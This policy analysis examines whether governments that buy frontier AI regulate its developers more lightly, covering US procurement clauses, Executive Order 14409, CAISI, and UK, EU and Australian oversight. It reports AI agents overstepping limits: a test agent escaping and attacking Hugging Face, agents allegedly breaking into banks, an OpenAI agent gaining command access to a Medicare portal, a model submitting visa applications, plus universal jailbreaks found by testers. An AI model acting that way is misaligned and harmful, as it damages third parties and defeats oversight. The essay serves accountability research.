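The government also had a sensible reason to keep using ChatGPT. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model OpenAI was testing, not from the product civil servants used. Banning ChatGPT would have disrupted their work without making OpenAI's tests safer. A condition on the tests would have been more useful, such as requiring OpenAI to tell GSA whenever an agent escaped. GSA's final AI clause, issued three days after the September disclosure, probably doesn't require that, because its reporting rule is mainly about government data.

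Fear of losing access to ChatGPT does not convincingly explain the civilian agencies' restraint, since they had dropped Claude quickly and still had cheap alternatives to ChatGPT. A more plausible explanation is that officials had a stake in adoption, since GSA was about to present the OpenAI deal as the next phase of a successful programme. The Pentagon may have had less choice, because it was relying on ChatGPT to help replace Claude on classified systems.

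Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't show whether being a customer makes the government a softer regulator. The White House publicly rebuked Anthropic in October and issued no similar statement about OpenAI in September, but the Super Intelligence Force did not yet exist when OpenAI made its disclosure. GSA also agreed new prices with Anthropic less than three weeks after the rebuke. It seems to have treated safety incidents and purchasing separately for both companies, regardless of which one the White House preferred.

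### What the states did

State governments reacted more forcefully to the same events. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to Inc. Russia, he wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. Bonta alleges in the complaint that the company admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

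Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into whether AI agents from OpenAI and other companies had broken into banks (Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành*). Eight other attorneys general had already sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

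The hypothesis predicts this contrast, since states don't rely on OpenAI to fight wars. But Bonta and Mayes are also Democrats, and neither answers to a president who wants AI companies to move faster. The federal campaign against state AI laws might not stop them, because California is suing under a general unfair competition law.

### Rival causes of light regulation

Ideology explains the early policy best. Trump removed Biden's AI rules within days of taking office, before the Pentagon had signed any of its large agreements with frontier developers. He has also backed the rapid construction of data centres, which gives officials a reason to avoid frightening investors even if their agencies don't use AI.

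Competition with China also encourages lighter regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" and called for removing regulatory barriers. An official who thinks American power depends on AI will want the government both to buy it and to leave its developers alone.

Lobbying is a third possible explanation for softer regulation. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Silicon Valley investors and executives were putting more than $100 million into political groups opposed to strict AI regulation. A developer could pay for that kind of influence without selling the government anything.

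Buying AI can also push the government to take more control. Klare lists the dispute with Anthropic over Claude among the reasons the administration moved away from its hands-off approach in June 2026, along with evidence of rogue behaviour and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The dispute made officials less willing to trust a supplier. But most of the control they took concerned vendors' power over government systems, so it did little to protect the public from dangerous models.

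### Data that would isolate the effect

A researcher would want a list of comparable incidents at companies with and without large government contracts, recording how serious each incident was, when the government learned of it and what it did. Suppose regulators acted on six in ten incidents at both groups before the contracts, and afterwards on three in ten at the suppliers and four in ten at the others. The fall of two in ten at both groups would reflect politics or other shared causes, and only the suppliers' further fall of one in ten could be an effect of the contracts.

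This would not work well in practice because only a few companies train frontier models, and four of them won Pentagon awards within about a month of each other. Public incident lists are also incomplete, if California is right about the 80 cases. The FTC's subpoenas could produce a better list, but the agency may never publish it.

Internal records could provide more direct evidence than statistics. An email showing that an official dropped an investigation because the Pentagon needed the company would be direct evidence, as FedRAMP's written reasoning was in the Microsoft case. The Justice Department's new task force will probably create some of these records, because its staff will know which cases prosecutors proposed and which they abandoned.

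The new Congress offers a natural test of whether dependence on AI suppliers softens oversight. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. The government's contracts will be much the same in February 2027 as they were in December. If Congress quickly becomes tougher on the same suppliers, party politics will have mattered more there than dependence. Federal agencies will still answer to Trump, so the best test of them will come if a model the Pentagon relies on develops a fault serious enough to justify switching it off.

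## Can governments use purchasing to demand safety conditions?

The Trump administration has refused to require licenses for AI models, but it still decides which ones the government buys. Federal agencies have used purchasing decisions before to change products that other customers also use. This took years each time, and it is harder to do with developers that earn very little from government.

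### From scoring advantage to market rule

An agency can favour tested models without making the test compulsory. Suppose it scores bids out of 100 and gives ten points to any developer that has submitted its model for government evaluation. An untested developer that would otherwise have beaten a tested rival by 82 points to 78 now loses by 82 to 88, and will probably submit its model before it bids again.

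Once every serious bidder takes part, the agency can turn the scoring advantage into a minimum requirement without losing any of them. Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a rule.

A contract requirement can reach companies that never deal with the government. Contractors pass some terms down to their subcontractors, a practice lawyers call flow-down. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" applies to subcontractors at every level, according to Tillipman. Even when a contract doesn't require flow-down, a contractor that certifies compliance may be liable under the False Claims Act if its supplier's failure makes the certification false, so it has good reason to get the same promise from the supplier in writing.

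Congress can create a purchasing requirement by statute, or a president can order one and have officials write it into standard contract terms. A contracting officer can also add one to a single invitation to bid, which is the quickest method and the hardest for outsiders to notice. Eyre argues that even these one-off terms can spread, because companies that lose one contract may adopt them to compete for the next.

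### Three precedents

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress strengthened the rule in 1998, and detailed standards took effect in 2001. Vendors began to document how accessible their products were, and other public bodies and large companies started asking for the same documents. Tillipman explains that vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain a separate federal version.

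AI safeguards may not spread the same way, because a developer can easily run one model with different safeguards for different customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A federal condition on what a model refuses could therefore affect only the government's version, while a condition on how the developer trains the model or protects it from theft would be harder to confine to one customer.

Agencies have also enforced Section 508 poorly. In 2023, more than 20 years after the standards took effect, GSA found that less than 30% of the government's most-used technology fully met them.

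FedRAMP, the security check for cloud services, began in 2011 as guidance from OMB. It soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. But a compulsory check can still fail, as it did when FedRAMP approved a Microsoft product that its reviewers could not properly assess.

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) met much more resistance. Defence contractors already had to protect sensitive information, but they mostly assessed themselves. In 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would require certification, and in 2020 it published a scheme with five levels. After complaints about cost and complexity, it cut the levels to three in 2021 and let many companies keep assessing themselves. It began adding the requirement to contracts only in November 2025, with a three-year rollout. The Pentagon expected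 an outside assessment at the middle level to cost a small company roughly $100,000.

Tillipman traces CMMC to a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information, so the whole process took 15 years. FedRAMP took 11 years to go from guidance to statute. Frontier developers replace their leading models within months, so a regulation that named particular AI tests would be out of date before it took effect. It would be better for the regulation to require developers to submit their models and let a testing office choose the tests.

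All three schemes became requirements, but others did not. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to draft a rule requiring software suppliers to submit evidence of secure development. President Trump cancelled the plan five months later. The precedents therefore show that a purchasing preference can become a market rule, but not how often this happens.

### The June 2026 executive order

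On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which get it early to strengthen their defences.

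The government could see a model long before the public does, though news reports often describe this simply as access before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March and to everyone on 1 May. The 30 days would begin at the end of January, three months before the public could use it.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. That wording followed a fight inside the administration. Tillipman reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May after phone calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, and the version he signed 12 days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made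 vetting compulsory. *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) reports that two industry groups welcomed the voluntary approach. They would probably resist a compulsory one.

The scheme also tests only cyber capabilities, so it would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The order does not set a standard that a model must meet, so a developer could submit a model, learn that it was exceptionally good at breaking into hospital networks, and release it anyway. Making participation compulsory would give the government a warning, but the government would need other contract terms to get the problem fixed.

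### What became of the framework

The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and kept it secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* quoted no details from it. The White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left developers of open models out of the preview.

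CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that companies don't have to say whether they took part in the testing, and nobody has to publish the results. OpenAI's Sam Altman did say that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the review "productive". An agency that wanted to give bidders credit for taking part would have to ask them for proof.

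Developers also face pressure to cooperate from outside procurement. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, in the eight weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. If developers join because they fear measures like these, a scoring advantage in federal contracts may add little incentive.

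### The civilian testing office

CAISI, the Commerce Department office, was already testing frontier models before Trump signed the order. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it renegotiated them and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. The agreements provide for tests before and after release, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do.

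CAISI also has a direct link to purchasing. In March it signed a memorandum with GSA to help evaluate models on GSA's USAi platform. GSA could use that arrangement to give tested models a scoring advantage, for example by listing them first.

But buyers and the public now learn less from CAISI's work. Tillipman cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they implemented the order. In November, three months after officials finished the framework, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described the office as having stopped publishing its research, so implementing the order no longer seems enough to explain the halt.

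The office, which the administration has renamed CAISI, still does some public work. In October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* described 600 chemistry questions that the office had developed with Scale AI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered a question even when they recognised that someone could misuse the information. A buyer could use results like these, but they come from a company that sells to the government, not from CAISI's own assessments.

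CAISI's independence is also in doubt. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told AP that CAISI had been asked to report informally to the White House. Supporters think closer ties could bring CAISI more money and influence, while critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress its findings.

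### Can a company contest a secret standard?

Tillipman argues that procurement could make the voluntary framework compulsory without a new law. Agencies mostly lack the staff and facilities to test a frontier model's cyber capabilities, and no official wants to be responsible for choosing the model that causes a major breach. They will therefore look for a central assessment to rely on. A covered designation is only a warning that a model is powerful, but a developer that has been through the process can present that as a credential.

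Trump's directive on "unbiased AI" shows how quickly an order can become a contract requirement. OMB issued guidance, and the Energy Department then made compliance a condition of award and payment. But no agency has publicly made participation in the frontier framework a condition of buying a model, so Tillipman's argument remains a forecast.

She objects to making the scheme compulsory in its present form because companies could not contest the standard. The NSA's director can designate a model whether or not its developer asks, officials share assessments only "as appropriate", and the order gives companies no right to a hearing or an appeal. If an agency marks down a bidder because its model did badly on the classified test, the bidder might be able to protest that the agency had not followed its published scoring rules, but probably could not show that the test was faulty. Juan Londoño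 of the Cato Institute raises a related worry in Tom's Hardware, that an administration could use the scheme against companies it is in conflict with.

Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. She proposes that CAISI publish the general method and accredit outside testers, and that the NSA provide classified threat information in an annex. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has long published thresholds such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is much harder to specify than key length, but officials could publish a threshold such as "completes a simulated attack that would take an expert 20 hours" and keep the simulated network secret.

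The NSA also sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Developers don't fund these centres, which avoids a weakness of FedRAMP, where Microsoft paid the firms that assessed its product. But the Pentagon, the largest buyer, does fund them, so they would be less independent of it than of the developers.

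### What a safety clause could require

An agency doesn't need the secret framework to ask for safety conditions. GSA's September clause already covers some of them, mainly those concerning government data. A broader clause could have five parts:

| Term | What the developer would have to do | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Give the results of agreed tests for each major version, including failures | CAISI or an accredited laboratory, by repeating a sample |
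| Incident notice | Report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovery, including those in training and testing | An outside auditor with access to logs; affected third parties |
| Audit access | Open its safety records and controls to an approved auditor every year | CAISI, by reviewing the auditor's work; the agency's inspector general for use inside government |
| Version control | Identify the exact model in use and give notice of changes | The agency for a model on its own servers; an auditor for one in the vendor's cloud |
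| Exit rights | Export data, help with the move and allow suspension after a serious breach | The agency, through a trial move to another model |

A small sample can expose a misleading evaluation. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards stop 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. If a laboratory sends 500 similar requests, it should expect about five to get through. If 25 do, the developer's tests were probably easier than the laboratory's, or the safeguards have weakened since. The clause would also have to specify a consequence, for example that the developer must fix the problem within 30 days or lose new orders.

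A requirement to report incidents is the hardest term to verify, because the developer usually finds out first. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) says that Anthropic told the State Department in October about its test model's visa applications, the first of which the model had submitted in May. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer some reason not to look for incidents, so the clause should also require monitoring. Officials could base the details on the ten voluntary federal practices for incidents in training and testing described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, which include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

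The audit term could build on promises developers have already made. Signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors and, by 31 January 2027, to have minimum standards for their internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A contract could make these promises enforceable at little extra cost to the companies. It should let the government choose the auditor from an approved list, since an auditor that depends on the developer for its next job has a reason to be lenient.

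Version control matters because testing one model provides little evidence about a different one. An agency that runs the model on its own servers can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and check that it matches that of the version a laboratory tested. It can't do this if the model runs in the vendor's cloud, but it could send the model the same questions every week and investigate if the answers changed sharply. The version-control clause should let a developer make urgent security fixes immediately and report them afterwards.

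Eyre recommends that contracts list specific penalties, up to termination. Smaller penalties are useful because an agency that can only terminate may tolerate a breach to avoid losing the model. An agency with more options could first withhold part of a payment, then stop new orders, and suspend the model only for a serious danger.

### State governments as buyers

States also set conditions when they buy technology. In 2023, California's governor ordered guidelines for buying generative AI, which the state published in March 2024. They require officials to assess the risks before a purchase and require bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer. The guidelines mainly help the state oversee its own use of AI and don't require frontier developers to report incidents in their laboratories.

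States can use federal standards in their own purchasing, as Texas does. Since 2022, the cloud services its agencies buy have generally had to be certified under TX-RAMP, a state programme that accepts federal FedRAMP authorisation as proof of security. A state could accept a CAISI assessment in the same way if CAISI gave developers something they could show to buyers. States also buy jointly through the cooperative NASPO ValuePoint, so one set of terms could apply to many of them.

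Purchasing may be the safest way for states to act while the federal government tries to override their AI laws. In his December 2025 order, Trump told officials to draft legislation that would override those laws but exempt states' rules on their own procurement and use of AI.

States can't use this exception to regulate companies through purchasing. The Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule on those grounds in 1986. The rule barred the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. In 1993 the Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to set labour conditions for a construction project it was paying for. On that reasoning, a state would have a stronger legal case for demanding test results for the model it was buying than for boycotting a developer over an incident elsewhere. The result would still depend on what any new federal law said.

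### The limits of buying power

Small contracts give an agency little to withhold. If the Pentagon held back 10% of the roughly $2 million it initially committed to each developer in 2025, each company would lose $200,000. A developer would probably accept a safety test that cost about that much, but not one that seriously delayed a product. At a revenue run rate of $65 billion, Anthropic takes in about $5.3 billion every 30 days. If a new model would raise sales by 5%, a 30-day delay would cost Anthropic about $270 million, more than the full $200 million ceiling of its former Pentagon agreement. A safety test could avoid such a delay if it ran alongside the developer's own tests.

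The threat of exclusion is stronger, as the Anthropic dispute showed. A future administration could threaten to exclude a developer that refused safety audits, but it would face similar legal objections if it went beyond its own purchases. It would also have few other developers to buy from. If only four developers make a model good enough for a task and two reject an audit, the agency must either choose between the other two or drop the condition. Developers know this, and vendors have already won changes to GSA's terms by objecting together.

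Lack of technical expertise is another constraint. An agency can receive a 200-page evaluation and have nobody who can tell whether the tests were too easy. A central office would solve much of this problem, but CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for only 40 assessments a year at $250,000 each.

The law also limits how far a president can go without Congress. Presidents have set conditions for contractors since at least 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in defence work. Eyre explains that many later orders relied on a 1949 procurement law, and that in 1979 a federal appeals court required such orders to have a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. Courts later disagreed over whether the law allowed Biden to make contractors vaccinate their staff. A requirement to test the model an agency uses is clearly connected to getting good value. The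 connection is weaker for a duty to report incidents with unreleased models, although those incidents can reveal more about a developer's safety.

A new president can also cancel conditions that rest on a predecessor's orders. In September 2024, Biden's OMB issued rules for buying AI that applied to new solicitations from 23 March 2025. Trump's OMB replaced them on 3 April, 11 days after they took effect. Statutes usually last longer, although the FedRAMP law is set to expire in December 2027. De Mooy describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, whether or not their developers sold to the government.

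## How do the UK, the EU and Australia combine buying with oversight?

American agencies could use their contracts to require testing that is now voluntary. Britain's agreements with developers cover both public services and safety research, but none is binding. In the EU, the European Commission regulates frontier developers while national governments make many of the purchases. Australia had no dedicated frontier AI law when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, and its government now plans to pass one.

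### Britain's memoranda

The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to explore how AI could improve online public services and to continue Anthropic's research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is broader. It mentions possible work on justice, defence and education, a possible role for OpenAI in new computing infrastructure, and a programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

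All three memoranda are voluntary and leave future procurement decisions open. The UK government (2025) says the one with DeepMind includes no financial commitments. But the government is also adopting these companies' products. It chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will start by helping people find jobs and training. Bathgate, in *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, reported that civil servants already used an OpenAI model to summarise responses to public consultations and Google's Gemini to digitise planning documents. Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI* adds that the DeepMind partnership could lead to a "Gemini for Government".

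The science and technology department that signed these memoranda also housed AISI, which has its own research agreement with DeepMind. The agreement provides for shared data and joint publications (AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*). One research topic is how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Working this closely gives testers information that outsiders lack, though they may be slower to criticise people they publish with.

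AISI has still produced findings that are unwelcome to developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. This is some evidence that a tester can work in partnership with developers and still report flaws in their models. But AISI can't order a developer to fix what it finds.

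### Does AISI's access depend on goodwill?

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it needs the goodwill of developers. In September 2026 it turned out to need the goodwill of the White House too.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

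Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The American explanation, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that officials wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models.

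Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. But Narayan conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

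Being a customer doesn't seem to have helped Britain. Anthropic was working on the GOV.UK assistant, but AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, and diplomacy rather than a contract restored its access. Britain could not have enforced anything in the memoranda. Even a binding contract might not have been enough, because a developer would probably obey its own government first.

The American government also combines trade and testing in its dealings with Britain. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, the two countries will promote exports of AI chips, data centres and models, and deepen the partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. British officials who want to keep that partnership have a reason to avoid disputes over American products.

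### The missing British bill

In an earlier response to MPs, the UK government said it would shortly consult on regulating the developers of the most powerful models and would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the UK still had no law on frontier AI safety, as MPs complained in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

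The House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Separating the two bodies would let AISI keep its research partnerships while an agency without such ties made the decisions. The regulator would still rely on AISI's evidence, so both would suffer if AISI lost access.

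The government may gain a narrower power first. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, leaving the details to secondary legislation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would allow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks ministers could inspect developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and points out that a near miss would not count. Miller's company sells protection against such agents, so he has an interest in calling the bill too weak. MPs were still debating the bill in late November, and the minister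 could not immediately give an example of what the clause would cover.

Smith mainly worries that developers will release their models later in countries that regulate them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. If she is right, strict rules slow access to models in countries that buy foreign AI. That gives officials who depend on the models a reason to regulate lightly, even if no developer asks them to.

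British ministers show little sign of having become complacent, however. In October the government gave AISI another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), many times CAISI's annual budget. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" if AI began to improve itself without human direction, but he still asked companies to cooperate with AISI rather than requiring it (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

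Parliament has found it hard to oversee AISI itself. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, was also concerned about officials leaving for industry. After the resignation of the chair of ARIA, the government's research funding agency, Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on moving between senior policy posts and large technology companies.

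### The EU's regulator and its buyers

The European Union has adopted binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, a step Britain has put off. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, which are part of the AI Act, against any developer that offers such models in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover equal to Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion. That is about 20 times what the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic in a year.

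The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission can therefore investigate a model that a company sells to banks, but has no authority over a targeting system that an army builds with the same model. This leaves oversight of the most sensitive government uses to national parliaments, courts and auditors, which face the same secrecy as their American counterparts.

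For civilian purchases, public buyers can use the EU's model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, and a lighter version for other systems. Topics include risk management, data quality, human oversight and audits. The clauses are voluntary and apply only to the system an agency buys, so a city council could use them to find out how a chatbot had handled a resident's claim, but not to learn about an accident in the developer's laboratory. The EU relies on the Commission to find out about such accidents.

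### Buying from Mistral

European governments also buy AI from European companies. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that trains general-purpose models. The agreement gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls.

This protects France against the problem Britain had in September, because the White House can't ask a French company to withhold a model from the French army. But Mistral still relies on American chips, and France is no less dependent on a single supplier. If staff build their procedures around Mistral's models, those models will be just as hard to replace as American ones. Mistral publishes the weights of some models, though, so the forces could keep running those if the company failed or raised its prices.

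Buying from domestic companies also creates a conflict of interest that Britain and Australia have mostly avoided. France's public investment bank owns shares in Mistral, so the French state is both a customer and a part-owner. A large fine on Mistral would cost the state money and might disrupt a military supplier.

The French government was protecting Mistral before the forces' agreement. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become one of its advisers. The final Act kept binding duties.

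France seems to have acted to protect a promising national company, not an existing supplier, since the contract came more than two years later. Now that the French forces use Mistral, the government has a second reason to defend it. But the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has no armed forces that depend on Mistral. The EU therefore separates the buyer from the regulator more clearly than the other governments do, although a member state can still lobby Brussels.

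The EU may soon encourage more buying from European companies. The Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing capacity in Europe and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that, according to the European Parliament's researchers, the proposal leaves out a support scheme for small and medium-sized companies that had been part of the preferred plan. Without that support, more of the benefit could go to the few European companies already large enough to replace an American supplier.

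### The Medicare breach

Australia's purchases appear modest. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search* reported in 2025 that the Department of Veterans' Affairs was using an OpenAI model to answer questions on its website. In April, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic that, like the British ones, covers both economic opportunities and safety. Australia's AI Safety Institute was still being set up in late May, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

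Less than four weeks later, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of official messages. The agent first failed to get private data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

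The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but told nobody in the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only on 19 September.

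The institute heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the government took nine days to pass the news on. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay by at least 26 days. It would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, or stopped an agency from overlooking its own safety institute.

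The messages also show how a government and a developer can come to share an interest in avoiding bad publicity. On 18 September, after OpenAI disclosed incidents in other countries, a ministerial adviser worried that it might announce this one too. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia replied that he would seek an agreement that neither side would go public without the other. There was good reason to wait because staff were still checking the system, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach less than a week later. But an agency that negotiates with a company over when to tell the public will find it harder to criticise that company for being slow.

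Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Both reactions were reasonable, because what the agent did was alarming but caused little damage.

### The inquiry and the new rules

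On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

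Public pressure seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. A week before the hearing, it reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon credited new real-time monitoring of models during tests and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic told the inquiry it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

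On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate to require frontier developers operating in Australia to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came with no draft law, start date or definition of which models the law would cover. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider time limits for reporting misbehaviour by AI agents.

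Australia did this while trying to attract investment from the same American companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This is evidence that a government that wants a developer's business will not always be lenient with it. But the announcement alone commits the government to little, and the evidence will be stronger if the definitions and penalties survive consultation.

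A purchasing contract would have been a poor substitute for a law. As in the Hugging Face attack, the government had not bought the agent, so an ordinary contract for the Veterans' Affairs search tool would not have covered it.

### Comparing the three

| | UK | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with developers | Memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; government tools that use their models | French forces' agreement with Mistral | Memorandum with Anthropic; OpenAI model at Veterans' Affairs |
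| Main overseer | AISI, which tests models but is not a regulator | European Commission | AI Safety Institute; regulator planned |
| Powers over frontier developers | No power to demand models; cyber bill pending | Evaluations, recalls and fines; exclusively military systems exempt | Mandatory rules announced but not drafted |
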